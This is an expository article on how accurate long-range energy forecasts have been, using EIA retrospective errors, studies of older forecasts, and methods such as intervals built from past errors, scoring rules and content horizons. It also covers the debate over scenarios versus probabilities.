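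EIA's *Annual Energy Outlook 2022 Retrospective* (2022) reports the errors for editions published since 1994. The average error in the table below is the mean of the absolute errors across all horizons. The last three columns show the standard deviation of the percentage errors at each horizon. EIA counts horizons from the year before publication.

| Quantity | Average error | Projections that were too high | 5 years | 10 years | 15 years |
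|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total energy use | 9.2% | 81% | 5.0% | 8.0% | 8.1% |
| Electricity sales | 7.4% | 71% | 4.6% | 8.6% | 12.3% |
| Petroleum use | 10.5% | 73% | 7.4% | 12.0% | 8.6% |
| Natural gas use | 8.9% | 55% | 10.6% | 15.8% | 10.1% |
| Coal use | 36.0% | 80% | 21.4% | 41.3% | 61.6% |
| Crude oil production | 19.4% | 32% | 16.0% | 21.2% | 21.3% |

The standard deviation of the projection errors for total energy use roughly triples between the first and ninth years, as it would for a random walk, and then levels off. For electricity sales, it grows almost in proportion to the horizon, as it would if the errors came from assuming the wrong growth rate.

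The random walk fitted earlier to US electricity use from 1990 to 2005 implies a standard deviation of only about 6.6 percent for forecast errors at fifteen years, even after allowing for error in the drift. Errors in the official projections varied almost twice as much.

The fifteen-year figures come from only 14 editions, and their projection periods overlap heavily. The lower values for petroleum and gas at fifteen years are therefore weak evidence that errors shrink at long horizons.

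The standard deviation can also be small when all the projections share a large error. For solar generation, it is only 0.2 percent at fourteen years, although the average error across all horizons is 46 percent. Only two editions were old enough to include in the fourteen-year figure, and both missed by nearly the same percentage. Detecting this problem requires the average error and the share of projections that were too high.

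EIA names its assumptions about oil prices and economic growth as two main sources of error. The 2006 edition assumed the economy would grow by an average of 3.1 percent a year up to 2021, but actual growth was 1.8 percent. That difference made projected national income about a quarter too high by 2021. Across all editions, projected energy use per dollar of income was also too high 96 percent of the time, so in the 2006 edition both errors tended to make projected energy use too high. Editions from 1996 to 1998 assumed too little economic growth, which would have offset part of the error in energy use per dollar.

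### Older forecasts for the year 2000

Craig, Gadgil and Koomey (2002), in *What Can History Teach Us*, compared older forecasts of US primary energy use in 2000 with the actual figure, about 103 EJ. The US Department of Energy had collected dozens of forecasts from the 1970s, and actual use was at the very bottom of their range. Four of the forecasts that Craig and colleagues discuss show how large the errors were:

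| Forecast | Main method | Use in 2000 | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent study, 1963 | Trends in each use, with expert judgement | 141 EJ | +37% |
| Last official forecast before the 1973 oil embargo | Constant growth rate | 201 EJ | +95% |
| Revision of the official forecast, 1975 | Allowance for higher prices and new policies | 172 EJ | +67% |
| Academic forecast, 1979 | Economic model with prices | 168 EJ | +63% |

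The official forecast of 201 EJ assumed that energy use would keep growing at 3.6 percent a year, similar to its growth in the previous two decades. A random walk with drift would have given much the same forecast. If the yearly shocks had a standard deviation of 3 percent and the forecaster estimated the drift from 20 annual changes, the 95 percent interval for 28 years ahead would have been roughly 120 to 335 EJ. Actual use was below this range.

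The 1963 study had the longest horizon but the smallest error of the four. It was almost exactly right for 1980, but only because two errors happened to cancel out. In the 1960s energy use grew faster than projected, and after the oil embargo it grew more slowly than projected. A reviewer who checked the forecast in 1980 would have been far too confident about its projection for 2000.

In their 1979 forecast, the economists Hudson and Jorgenson assumed oil and electricity prices close to the actual prices in 2000, yet their forecast of energy use for that year was still more than 60 percent too high. Craig and colleagues cite later work by Sanstad and others, who found that models of this type give the right consumption for 2000 only if energy prices are set several times higher than they were. Sanstad and his co-authors think the models failed because they did not let technology respond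 to economic conditions.

Craig and colleagues cite Huss's study of shorter-range forecasts by electricity companies from 1972 to 1982, in which econometric methods were no more accurate than extending trends or using judgement.

Knowledge from outside the series sometimes helped. By the late 1970s, nearly every household in California's Sacramento valley had air conditioning, so the state's energy commission reasoned that this source of demand had little room to grow. This helped it correctly predict that electricity demand would grow more slowly.

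Forecasts of percentage shares had similar problems. In the 1960s, the engineer Chauncey Starr noticed that the share of US primary energy used to make electricity had been growing by 2.6 percent a year. Extending that growth gave a forecast of 50 percent for 2000, but the actual figure was 33 percent.

Modelling the share in log-odds would have corrected only part of this error. Working backwards from 50 percent at Starr's growth rate gives 14 percent in 1950 and 23 percent in 1970. Extending the log-odds trend between those years gives about 44 percent in 2000, still 11 percentage points too high.

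### Projections for other countries

The same problems appear outside the United States. Linderoth (2002), in *Forecast errors in IEA-countries' energy consumption*, compared forecasts for IEA member countries with their actual energy use in 1985, 1990 and 1995. The 1979 oil crisis led to forecasts that were much too high. Correcting for economic growth reduced these errors but not those from other periods. The 1986 fall in oil prices had no comparable effect in the opposite direction.

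Even when the error in a country's total was small, the errors for individual sectors were often large. Forecasts for industry tended to be too high and those for transport too low. Linderoth also found almost no significant correlation between the errors for the three years, so an accurate forecast for one year was little evidence that a country's next forecast would be accurate.

Errors in the forecasts for individual sectors cancelled out in the United States too. *An Evaluation of errors in US energy forecasts* reports an average error of 0.1 percent for five-year forecasts of total energy use, with overestimates offsetting underestimates. Forecasts for industry were on average 5.9 percent too high, and those for transport 4.5 percent too low.

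In fast-growing economies, official projections have often been too low. Most reference projections that the EIA and the IEA published for China from 2004 to 2019 underestimated its total energy use, especially at longer horizons. Turkey's lower official scenario was close to actual electricity use, but the higher one was far too high. No single correction would therefore suit every country.

World totals have been easier to project. In *Hits and Misses*, Pielke concludes from data collected by Lopez and colleagues that the IEA's projections under existing policies compare well with actual world energy demand from 1995 to 2022. Errors for different countries can cancel out in a world total, so this result offers limited reassurance to someone planning for a single country.

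### A forecast of no change

Comparing a projection with a much simpler one helps show whether it is useful. In *Empirical prediction intervals improve energy forecasting*, Kaack, Apt and colleagues (2017) made this comparison for 18 quantities in the EIA outlooks. The quantities covered production, consumption and prices for several fuels, as well as total energy use and energy use in homes, businesses and transport. The researchers tested the 2003 to 2014 editions against outcomes up to 2015. They left out the 2009 edition because EIA had revised its reference case but not its alternative scenarios.

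A persistence forecast assumes that the future value will equal the latest one, as does the central forecast of a random walk without drift. Persistence was more accurate than the reference case for 10 of the 18 quantities. For electricity sales, it was clearly the best of the methods compared, because sales had stopped growing.

Kaack and colleagues were surprised by this result and thought it probably reflected the flat trends of that decade. A persistence forecast, which assumes no growth, would have done badly in earlier decades of rapid growth. It would also be too low now that US electricity demand is rising again. The test therefore shows that a detailed model can lose to a very simple rule when a trend ends, but not that persistence is generally better.

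Kaack and colleagues also fitted a straight line to the latest seven values of each series. It was significantly more accurate than the reference case for eight quantities. This comparison favours the line because they chose seven years after trying windows of five to ten years on the test period itself, which a forecaster in 2003 could not have done.

### How often scenarios contained the outcome

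Each EIA outlook includes alternative scenarios with different assumptions, for example about oil prices or economic growth. Kaack and colleagues took the highest and lowest scenario values for each year and found that the actual value fell between them only 13.7 percent of the time on average, at horizons of two to nine years. The range is therefore much too narrow to use as a prediction interval. EIA does not attach probabilities to its scenarios, and most of them change only one or a few assumptions at a time.

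Shlyakhter (1994), in *Uncertainty Estimates in Scientific Models*, measured how far outcomes fell outside such ranges. He used projections for 1990 from the EIA outlooks of 1983, 1985 and 1987, each covering about 180 producing or consuming sectors. He divided each error by the distance from the reference value to the high or low value on the same side. A result of one means the outcome was at the edge of the range, and a result of two means it was twice as far from the reference value as the edge.

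Shlyakhter treated the range as one standard deviation on either side. With a normal distribution, about 32 percent of outcomes should then fall outside the range, and only about 5 percent should be more than twice as far away as its edge. The errors instead followed a curve with much longer tails. With the value he estimated for its one parameter, the share of errors larger than x times the range is roughly

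e^(−x/3)

About 72 percent of outcomes fall outside the published range, 51 percent are more than twice as far from the reference value as the range's limits, and 19 percent are more than five times as far. The limits would have to be about nine times as far from the reference value to contain 95 percent of outcomes.

These figures exclude about a quarter of the sectors, those where the error was more than 100 times the published range. Shlyakhter left them out because he thought uncertainty in the model's inputs could not explain such large errors. However, all the outcomes were for a single year, so the number of sectors overstates the amount of independent evidence.

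In *Quantifying the credibility of energy projections from trends in past data*, Shlyakhter, Kammen and colleagues (1994) also considered triangular distributions, which have a peak in the middle and fixed end points. These performed even worse than the normal distribution because they assign zero probability to extreme outcomes.

Shlyakhter shows that the same long-tailed pattern arises if the errors are normal but forecasters underestimate their standard deviation, by a little in some cases and by a lot in others. The shocks themselves therefore may not have long tails, and a normal distribution may work reasonably well if its width comes from past errors instead of the forecaster's own range.

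EIA's 1987 forecasts for 1990 were somewhat more accurate than its 1983 ones, but their ranges were also narrower, so outcomes were about as likely to fall far outside the range. Combining the sectors into larger groups did not make such misses less likely.

### Intervals from past errors

A forecaster can use past errors to put an interval around a new projection. Kaack and colleagues grouped the errors in past EIA outlooks by horizon, so that errors from five-year projections determine the interval for the fifth year. They compared four versions of the method:

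| Method | Shape of the interval | Centre | Quantities for which it was best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past errors as they occurred | Copies the past errors | Reference case corrected for the median past error | 2 |
| Past errors, centred | Copies the past errors | Reference case | 4 |
| Normal, from past errors | Normal distribution | Reference case | 9 |
| Normal, from past changes | Normal distribution | Reference case | 3 |

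To fit a normal distribution to past errors, the analyst needs only their standard deviation at each horizon. Suppose the reference case projects electricity sales of 4,000 TWh ten years ahead. Past errors at that horizon had a standard deviation of 8.0 percent of actual sales, so 95 percent of errors should lie between −15.7 and +15.7 percent. The interval for actual sales runs from 4,000/1.157 to 4,000/0.843, or about 3,460 to 4,740 TWh.

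The version based on past changes needs no old forecasts. The analyst calculates the percentage change over every past ten-year period and uses the standard deviation of those changes to set the ten-year interval. If the series is a random walk with drift, that standard deviation is close to σ√10, where σ is the standard deviation of the annual changes. The method therefore puts something like a random walk's interval around a projection from a different model.

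This version is useful when an agency has few past forecasts, but the method still needs a long record of the series. Kaack and colleagues had historical values from 1985 onward. The 18 values up to 2002 give 17 changes over one year but only nine over nine years, which overlap heavily.

### Scoring the intervals

Kaack and colleagues scored each method with the continuous ranked probability score, which measures how close a whole forecast distribution is to the outcome. For an outcome y and two independent random draws X and X′ from the forecast distribution, it is

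average |X − y| − ½ × average |X − X′|

A lower score is better. The first term measures how far the forecast is from the outcome, and the second lowers the score for forecasts that express uncertainty. With a single forecast value, the second term is zero and the score is the size of the error.

Suppose a reference case is 100 TWh, with scenarios of 95 and 105 TWh, and actual consumption is 90 TWh. The reference case alone scores 10. Giving the three values equal probabilities scores 7.8, and a normal distribution around 100 with a standard deviation of 10 scores 6.0. If actual consumption is 100 TWh instead, the scores are 0, 1.1 and 2.3, so the method also penalises intervals that are wider than necessary.

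In the test on EIA outlooks, the normal distribution based on past errors scored significantly better than the scenarios for all 18 quantities. Kaack and colleagues also tested a more generous interpretation of the scenarios, which treats the distance to the farthest scenario as only one standard deviation. The best method for each quantity still scored significantly better than the scenarios for every quantity except petroleum consumption.

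The ranking of the four methods is less certain. The best and second-best methods differed by only 0.2 percent for natural gas consumption and 2.1 percent for electricity sales. The two normal distributions often gave similar results, and the one based on past errors ranked first or second for 14 quantities.

Correcting for past bias, for example by lowering a new projection because most earlier ones were too high, usually made the result worse. The median past error was a poor guide to the next error. The exceptions were coal production and energy use in homes. Centring the interval on the reference case avoids a harmful correction, although the interval will be off-centre if the old bias continues.

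The ranking covers only horizons of two to nine years. The test included eleven outcomes at two years and five at nine, too few to say much about individual quantities. Kaack and colleagues also treated errors from different editions as independent in their significance test, although they found that these errors were strongly correlated at longer horizons. Their evidence that the scenario ranges were too narrow is much stronger than their evidence for any one replacement, and none of it covers intervals for twenty or thirty years ahead.

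### Whether the errors have grown

An interval from past errors has the right coverage only if future errors are similar to past ones. EIA later adopted Kaack and colleagues' calculation in its 2022 review, so it is possible to compare the standard deviations from two sets of editions:

| Quantity, ten years ahead | Editions of 1982–2016 | Editions of 1994–2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Total energy use | 9.8% | 8.0% |
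| Electricity sales | 8.0% | 8.6% |
| Petroleum use | 13.1% | 12.0% |
| Natural gas use | 12.9% | 15.8% |
| Coal use | 19.0% | 41.3% |
| Crude oil production | 14.4% | 21.2% |

The results are similar for total energy use and electricity. For coal, the newer figure is more than twice the older one, so an interval based on the earlier editions would have been less than half as wide as one based on the later editions. The method works best when no large change is under way, and it is hard to tell from the record when one will begin.

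Extreme errors in the EIA outlooks became more common for a time. One definition counts the highest and lowest 2.5 percent of errors for each quantity, separately for short, medium and long horizons. By this measure, 15 of 17 quantities had extreme errors more often in projections for 2005 to 2014 than in those for the previous decade. For 10 quantities, including total energy use and electricity sales, every extreme error on the high side was in a projection for 2005 to 2014.

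In simulations where extreme errors were equally likely in every period, an increase in extreme errors for at least 15 quantities occurred less than 5 percent of the time, and the concentration of high errors in 10 quantities less than 0.5 percent of the time. The first result is less convincing than it looks because errors for neighbouring years and editions tend to be similar, which the simulations did not allow for. For example, a single recession can make many projections too high at once.

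The quantities also changed more abruptly after 2005, but this may have been chance. The largest yearly rise and largest yearly fall in each of the 17 quantities between 1949 and 2014 make 34 extreme changes. Of these, 18 were before 1975, seven were in the 30 years from 1975 to 2004, and nine were in the 10 years from 2005 to 2014. Because the quantities move closely together, there would be about a 27 percent chance of at least nine in that last decade even if their volatility had not changed. The quiet years from 1975 to 2004 may have been the unusual ones, so an estimate of σ based mostly on them may be too low.

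Earlier studies found little improvement in accuracy over time. *An Evaluation of errors in US energy forecasts* found no evidence of improvement in any sector for forecasts made between 1982 and 2003. Bentzen and Linderoth (2001) studied official projections from sixteen OECD countries since the 1970s and found weak evidence of improvement for total energy use and less for individual sectors. Errors in these projections also grew with the forecast horizon.

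### Whether a projection should count as a forecast

EIA describes its outlooks as what could happen under stated assumptions, not what will happen. In its 2003 evaluation, EIA explained that the law requires it to be neutral on policy, so it leaves out future measures even when they seem likely. EIA had already conceded in its *Annual Energy Outlook Forecast Evaluation* that assuming unchanged laws "virtually guarantees that the forecasts will be in error". On this view, it is unfair to count every difference between a projection and the outcome as a failure of the model.

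Craig and colleagues add that a projection can turn out wrong because it succeeded as a warning. If it warns of a shortage and the government responds by promoting efficiency, energy use will be lower than projected.

The assumption of unchanged laws explains some of the errors. New efficiency rules tend to reduce energy use, which helps explain why EIA nearly always overestimated energy use per dollar of income. The reference case also assumes that tax credits for wind and solar power will expire on schedule, but Congress extended them several times, so the projections for both were too low.

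Other large errors had little to do with the law. The reference case did not include the 2008 financial crisis or the full effect of new drilling methods on oil and gas production. To measure how much of the total error came from new laws, researchers would have to rerun the old models with those laws included.

Kaack and colleagues accept the distinction but still treat the reference case as a forecast, because policy analysts and investors often use it as one. The objection matters more when comparing the reference case with an ARIMA model. Past energy data include the effects of every law that took effect during the record, so extrapolating an ARIMA model's drift implicitly assumes that new laws will keep affecting growth about as much as before. That assumption is more realistic for predicting how much energy a country will probably use, but the right starting point for estimating a proposed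 law's effect is a projection without that law.

Adding an interval based on past errors makes a projection more like a forecast. Those errors include the effects of laws passed after each edition, so the interval makes some allowance for future legislation. The allowance will be too small if a country changes its energy laws much more over the next thirty years than it did over the period the errors cover.

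## When a long-range forecast stops being informative

An ARIMA model can produce a forecast for any horizon, but whether that forecast is still informative depends on the test. Researchers usually test whether the model is more accurate than the series' long-run average. For a series that does not return to a stable average, a fairer benchmark is persistence, the forecast of no change. A planner may care more about whether the forecast interval is narrow enough to affect a decision and whether it contains the actual value as often as stated. A forecast can pass some of these tests and fail others at the same horizon.

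### Accuracy compared with the long-run average

Galbraith measures what a model adds to the long-run average with a content function. At horizon h, it is

C(h) = 1 − (mean squared error of the model)/(mean squared error of the average)

A content of 25 percent means the model's mean squared error is a quarter lower than that of a forecast that always equals the average. The content horizon is the horizon beyond which the model is no more accurate than that forecast.

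If half of any deviation from average growth carries over to the next year (φ = 0.5) and the analyst knows the coefficients exactly, the variance of the forecast error h years ahead is 1 − φ²ʰ times the ordinary variance of growth. The forecast's information content, meaning the share of that ordinary variance it removes, is therefore φ²ʰ. This is 25 percent at one year, 6 percent at two and 0.1 percent at five. With φ = 0.3, it is 9 percent at one year and less than 1 percent at two.

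With known coefficients, forecast content approaches zero but never reaches it, so Galbraith also reports the last horizon at which it is at least 5 percent. That horizon is one year for φ = 0.3, two years for φ = 0.5 and six years for φ = 0.8. Errors in estimated coefficients reduce content and can make it slightly negative. Unusually large shocks hardly affect content. In one simulation, one-step content was 79.4 percent with normal shocks and 79.6 percent with longer-tailed shocks.

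A planner usually wants to know total growth up to a future year, not growth in that year alone. Content for total growth falls more slowly because the total includes the first few years, which are the most predictable. With φ = 0.5, content is 25 percent over one year, 3.8 percent over ten and 1.2 percent over thirty. A thirty-year forecast from this model is therefore barely more accurate than one that starts from the latest level and adds average growth every year.

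### Estimates for economic series

Galbraith used several decades of data for Canada and the United States to estimate content horizons, the points beyond which forecasts stop being informative. Forecasts of quarterly GDP growth had virtually no content beyond two quarters. For monthly inflation, content lasted about 24 months in Canada and 40 in the United States. Daily weather forecasts, by comparison, are useful for about ten days. He thought publishing such limits for economic forecasts would serve as "a check on charlatanism" and help users.

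Galbraith and Tkacz (2007), in *How Far Can Forecasting Models Forecast?*, extended the estimates to 19 Canadian and US series, with data from 1969 to 2004. They tried autoregressive models, models that summarise up to 229 other economic series, and combinations of the two. They then looked at how far ahead about eighty published studies had forecast. For the United States, the comparison includes:

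| Series | Last horizon with at least 5% content | Longest published horizon | Median study's longest horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDP growth | 1 quarter | 40 quarters | 8 quarters |
| Industrial production | 1 month | 36 months | 36 months |
| Inflation | At least 36 months | 40 quarters | 24 months |

The published studies do not all measure a variable in the same way, so the comparison is approximate. Galbraith and Tkacz do not call the longer forecasts mistakes, since users may need a figure for a distant year and the long-run average may be the best one available. They recommend that forecasters who go beyond the content horizon say so and refer readers to the long-run behaviour of the series. Similarly, a meteorologist asked for the temperature on a date next year would give the historical average for that date.

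They also warn that a change in a series' average can make its content horizon look longer than it is. Suppose energy use grows by an average of 5 percent a year for 25 years and 1 percent for the next 25, with independent yearly shocks that have a standard deviation of 3 percentage points. Past growth doesn't help predict these shocks. But a forecaster who uses the current period's average has a mean squared error of 9 squared percentage points, compared with 13 for one who uses the fifty-year average. Growth therefore appears to have a content of 31 percent one year ahead, entirely because of a single break that past data could not have predicted.

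In *How far can we forecast?*, Breitung and Knüppel (2018) developed formal tests for the content horizon, the point beyond which a forecast is no longer informative. One test compares a forecast's mean squared error with the variance of the outcomes, and another checks whether forecasts and outcomes are positively correlated. The analyst tests one quarter ahead, then two, and stops at the first horizon where the test does not show that the forecast is informative. They applied the tests to averages of professional forecasts for the G7 countries and the euro area. Forecasts of GDP growth were informative for only two quarters on average, and forecasts of the main economic variables in general were informative for barely more than two to four quarters.

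The tests can also underestimate how far ahead forecasts are informative, because they may miss information in a small sample. Their results also depend on the benchmark. The 2018 test compares forecasts with the average of the outcomes, which nobody knew when the forecasts were made. Breitung and Knüppel (2021) added a comparison with the average of the data available at the time, and still found that the forecasts were barely informative beyond two to four quarters.

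None of these studies covers energy, and most use monthly or quarterly data. Galbraith cautions that a content horizon applies only to the observation interval used to estimate it, so the results cannot be converted into years for annual energy data. The carry-over in energy growth from one year to the next, φ, is a better guide. When φ is between 0.3 and 0.5, the content horizon is one or two years at the 5 percent level.

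### Whether a better model can extend the horizon

Brisson, Campbell and Galbraith (2003), in *Forecasting Some Low-Predictability Time Series Using Diffusion Indices*, tested models that draw on many economic series. They found that these models improved short-range forecasts of output and investment growth, but found no evidence that the models extended the maximum horizon at which forecasts are informative.

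*On the Limits of Prediction* (Catt, 2026) shows that the data a forecaster uses limit how well any model can predict. The paper scores a forecast by the logarithm of the probability density it gives to the actual outcome. On this score, the most any model can gain on average over the long-run distribution is the mutual information between the future value and the forecaster's data. For the growth series above, with normal shocks, this maximum gain is −½ ln(1 − φ²ʰ) at h years ahead. With φ = 0.5, even a perfect model gives values near the outcome only about 15 percent more probability than the long-run distribution does one year ahead, 3 percent more at two years and 0.05 percent more at five.

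Catt lets the user decide how small a gain is still worth the effort. His limit also depends on the information used. A neural network trained on past consumption cannot exceed it, but a forecaster who knows that a large aluminium smelter will close in four years has information that past consumption does not contain. Like Galbraith's measure, the limit is constant only if the process does not change over time.

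### Why the measure applies to growth rates

A random walk does not return to a fixed average, so almost any forecast of its level looks good when compared with the average of past levels. Suppose the invented country's consumption has grown by 2 percent a year for fifty years and is now 100 TWh. In logarithms, the average of the record is 0.5 below the latest value. Compared with that average, a forecast of no change has a content of more than 99 percent one year ahead. At thirty years its content is still about 69 percent, even though it is 45 percent below the central forecast of 182 TWh.

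Breitung and Knüppel apply their tests to the yearly changes of a series that needs differencing. In a random walk with drift, the best forecast of any future year's change is the average change, so forecasts of the changes are no more informative than that average at any horizon. A forecast of the level can still be useful because it adds average growth to the latest level.

### Accuracy compared with no change

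Breitung and Knüppel note that a no-change forecast is the more suitable benchmark for a wandering series. The statistician Henri Theil proposed a coefficient in 1958 for comparing a model with this benchmark. It is the square root of the ratio of the model's squared errors to those of the no-change forecast, so a value close to one means that the model adds little.

If average growth is μ and the analyst estimates it from n yearly changes, the mean squared errors for a random walk at horizon h are

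Estimated drift: σ²(h + h²/n)

No change: σ²h + μ²h²

Using the estimated drift gives a more accurate forecast than assuming zero drift if the true average annual growth, μ, is larger in absolute value than σ/√n. Here σ is the standard deviation of the annual shocks and n is the number of annual changes in the record. The condition is the same at every horizon. If σ is 3 percent, average growth must exceed 0.42 percentage points a year with 50 changes, or 0.67 points with 20.

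If growth averages 1 percent a year and the model is estimated from 50 annual changes, Theil's coefficient falls from 0.96 at one year to 0.61 at thirty. The model's advantage over a no-change forecast therefore grows with the horizon, as long as average growth stays the same. When growth stops, the no-change forecast becomes more accurate, as it was in some years for US electricity sales, when it had smaller errors than the official reference case.

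### Whether consumption will rise or fall

Some decisions depend mainly on whether consumption will be higher or lower than today. Suppose the invented country's average growth is 1 percent a year instead of 2, still with shocks of 3 percent. If the analyst knows the drift exactly, the 95 percent interval for the total change in the logarithm of consumption is

0.01h ± 1.96 × 0.03√h

Ten years ahead, the forecast interval for the total change in national energy consumption runs from a fall of 8 percent to a rise of 33 percent. The interval continues to include zero change until about 35 years ahead.

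Estimating the drift adds h²/n to the h under the square root. The interval then excludes zero when

h > kn/(n − k), where k = (1.96σ/μ)²

Here k is 34.6, so the record needs at least 35 yearly changes for the interval ever to exclude zero. The table assumes that the estimated drift is 1 percent and that σ is known:

| Yearly changes in the record | Years until the interval excludes zero | Chance of a rise after 10 years | Chance of a rise after 30 years |
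|---|---|---|---|
| Drift known exactly | 35 | 85% | 97% |
| 100 | 53 | 84% | 95% |
| 50 | 112 | 83% | 93% |
| 20 | Never | 81% | 88% |

Estimated from 20 changes, average growth has a 95 percent range of −0.3 to 2.3 percent a year, so forecasting further ahead never establishes at that level of confidence whether consumption will rise or fall. But a rise over thirty years is still seven times as likely as a fall, so the forecast is useful to planners even though its interval includes zero.

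The chance that consumption will rise increases with the horizon because expected growth accumulates faster than the interval widens. The calculation assumes that average growth stays constant for decades, which is a strong assumption for energy use.

Other decisions depend on how much consumption rises. Suppose a country now uses 100 TWh and its government is considering reserving land for a new power line. The country will need the line if consumption exceeds 120 TWh in thirty years. The central forecast based on 50 past changes is 135 TWh, with a 95 percent interval of 90 to 203 TWh. That interval includes outcomes where the line is unnecessary and outcomes where it is far too small, but there is a 71 percent chance that the country will need it.

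If failing to reserve needed land costs three times as much as reserving land unnecessarily, the government should reserve the land whenever the chance of needing it is above 25 percent. The forecast is precise enough for that decision, but it is much less useful for deciding how many power stations to build for the same year, because its upper limit is more than twice its lower limit.

### When the stated probability is wrong

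How reliable a forecast must be also depends on the decision. If the true standard deviation of the forecast error is 50 percent larger than the analyst's estimate, the chance of exceeding 120 TWh is 65 percent instead of 71, and the government should still reserve the land. But the chance of exceeding the upper limit of 203 TWh is 9.6 percent instead of 2.5, so an engineer who sized the grid for that limit would have accepted almost four times the intended risk of a shortage.

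Extreme probabilities are the hardest to check. A national record contains only one or two separate thirty-year periods, while an event with a 2.5 percent chance should occur in about one in forty such periods. A thirty-year forecast interval can therefore be useful for comparing likely outcomes even when its outer limits rest mostly on assumptions.

### Objections to long-range point forecasts

In *Energy at the Crossroads*, Smil (2006) argues that energy forecasts are "not worth even the cost of the cheapest acid paper" used to print them. In 1974, the US Atomic Energy Commission forecast 1,200 gigawatts of nuclear capacity for 2000, but capacity that year was less than a tenth of that. Amory Lovins, an opponent of nuclear power, expected in 1976 that renewables would supply about 32 EJ of US energy by 2000, but by Smil's count the new sources supplied 3.2 EJ. Smil also mentions OPEC's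 forecast that oil would fall to $20 a barrel by 2025, published shortly before the price began to climb above $70.

Smil had already called for an end to "all detailed quantitative point forecasts" in a 2003 book. According to *Energy Futures*, James MacKenzie's 2004 review of the book in *Issues in Science and Technology*, Smil accepts only two ways of looking ahead. One is to examine contingencies, such as a worldwide depression or a war in the Middle East. The other is to look for "no-regrets" policies, which would be worthwhile whatever happens.

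Smil chose his examples because they failed, and most of them concern new technologies or prices, which are harder to forecast than total consumption. Still, the official US forecasts of total energy use for 2000 were also far too high. But his own argument allows some long-range prediction. He thinks that new energy sources take decades to gain a large share of the market because existing equipment is expensive and lasts a long time. If so, a forecaster can usefully rule out some changes as very unlikely within ten or twenty years.

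Morgan (2013), in *NEEDED*, objects specifically to forecasts that give one figure for each year, calling them "often close to meaningless". Adding an interval partly answers this criticism, because a point forecast alone looks as precise at thirty years as at one.

Craig and colleagues argue that a long-range forecast can be useful even if it turns out to be wrong. It may give planners insight, change how the public sees a problem, reflect current understanding of the physics and economics, or draw attention to an emerging trend. This defence fits detailed models better than ARIMA, because an ARIMA forecast shows where past growth would lead if it continued but does not explain that growth.

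### The case for scenarios

A scenario describes one way the future could develop, usually without a probability. *A History of Energy and Societal Scenarios for a World in Transition* (Jefferson, 2022) draws on fifty years of work with the oil company Shell and other organisations. Jefferson accepts that no one can foresee the future with certainty, but argues that alternative scenarios help show opportunities, physical limits and conflicts between goals. Scenarios can also include changes that have no precedent in the data, which ARIMA models cannot do.

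Legal Planet's *Scenarios* (2018) argues that EIA's projections have a very poor record as predictions, but provide a baseline for judging how a disruptive event would alter the energy system. For instance, a planner can compare the same projection with and without an oil boycott, even if both versions are wrong about total demand.

Granger Morgan and David Keith criticised this use of scenarios in 2008, arguing that detailed stories make people overconfident. Each added detail makes a scenario less likely, but it also makes the scenario easier to imagine, so it tends to seem more likely. Suppose a scenario for high electricity use combines fast economic growth, rapid adoption of electric cars and a wave of new factories, with independent chances of 60, 50 and 40 percent. The chance of all three is only 12 percent. High electricity use could also have other causes, which readers may overlook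 once they have a vivid story in mind. A workshop paper from Carnegie Mellon University discusses Morgan and Keith's argument in relation to the work of the EIA, the IEA and the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC).

A small set of scenarios can also leave out whole sources of uncertainty. IRGC's *Assessment of Future Energy Demand* (2015), a workshop report, notes that energy scenarios have traditionally concentrated on supply and paid less attention to how people use energy. The outcome usually fell outside the range of the EIA scenarios, which shows that scenarios can look varied and still cover too narrow a range.

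Supporters can answer that scenarios are meant to test a plan and need not include what actually happens, but someone still has to choose which scenarios to use. Pielke points out that scenarios must be somewhat plausible to be useful in practice. Judging plausibility requires at least a rough idea of probability, even if nobody writes down a number.

### The case for probabilities

The IPCC faced a similar dispute when it described its emissions scenarios as plausible but gave no further likelihoods, a choice that Sheehan and Jones say caused considerable debate. They suggest projecting likely emissions under unchanged policies for some decades, which would use the information that existing economic and energy systems already contain about the future.

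*Probabilistic Projections of Baseline 21st Century CO2 Emissions* (2019) fits a simple economic model to past data to produce a probability distribution for emissions. It argues that poorly calibrated projections lead to poor decisions about risk, but acknowledges that researchers do not agree on the right distribution. Critics of probabilities can cite this as a reason to leave them out, since a precise percentage may hide disagreement about the model.

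Decision-makers need probabilities even when a set of scenarios omits them. A government deciding whether to reserve land, for example, is acting on some view of how likely it is to need that land. Without published probabilities, readers may treat all the scenarios as equally likely or assume that the middle one is the forecast. Morgan has worked on using the past errors of energy forecasts to describe uncertainty, which gives the probabilities some basis besides personal judgement.

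Scenarios and probabilities can also work together. For the decision about the power line, a forecaster could publish an interval for each of three assumptions about how average growth changes after the first ten years. The forecaster estimates current growth at 1 percent a year from 50 past changes, and any error in that estimate affects all thirty years:

| Average growth after year 10 | Central forecast for year 30 | 95% interval | Chance of exceeding 120 TWh |
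|---|---|---|---|
| Falls by 1 point | 111 TWh | 74–166 TWh | 35% |
| Stays the same | 135 TWh | 90–203 TWh | 71% |
| Rises by 1 point | 165 TWh | 110–248 TWh | 94% |

If the threshold for reserving the land is a 25 percent chance of needing it, the government should reserve it under all three assumptions and does not have to decide which is most likely. If the two possible mistakes are equally bad, the threshold is 50 percent and the decision depends on whether growth falls. In that case, considering only the first two rows, the government should leave the land unreserved if it thinks the chance that growth will fall is above 58 percent.
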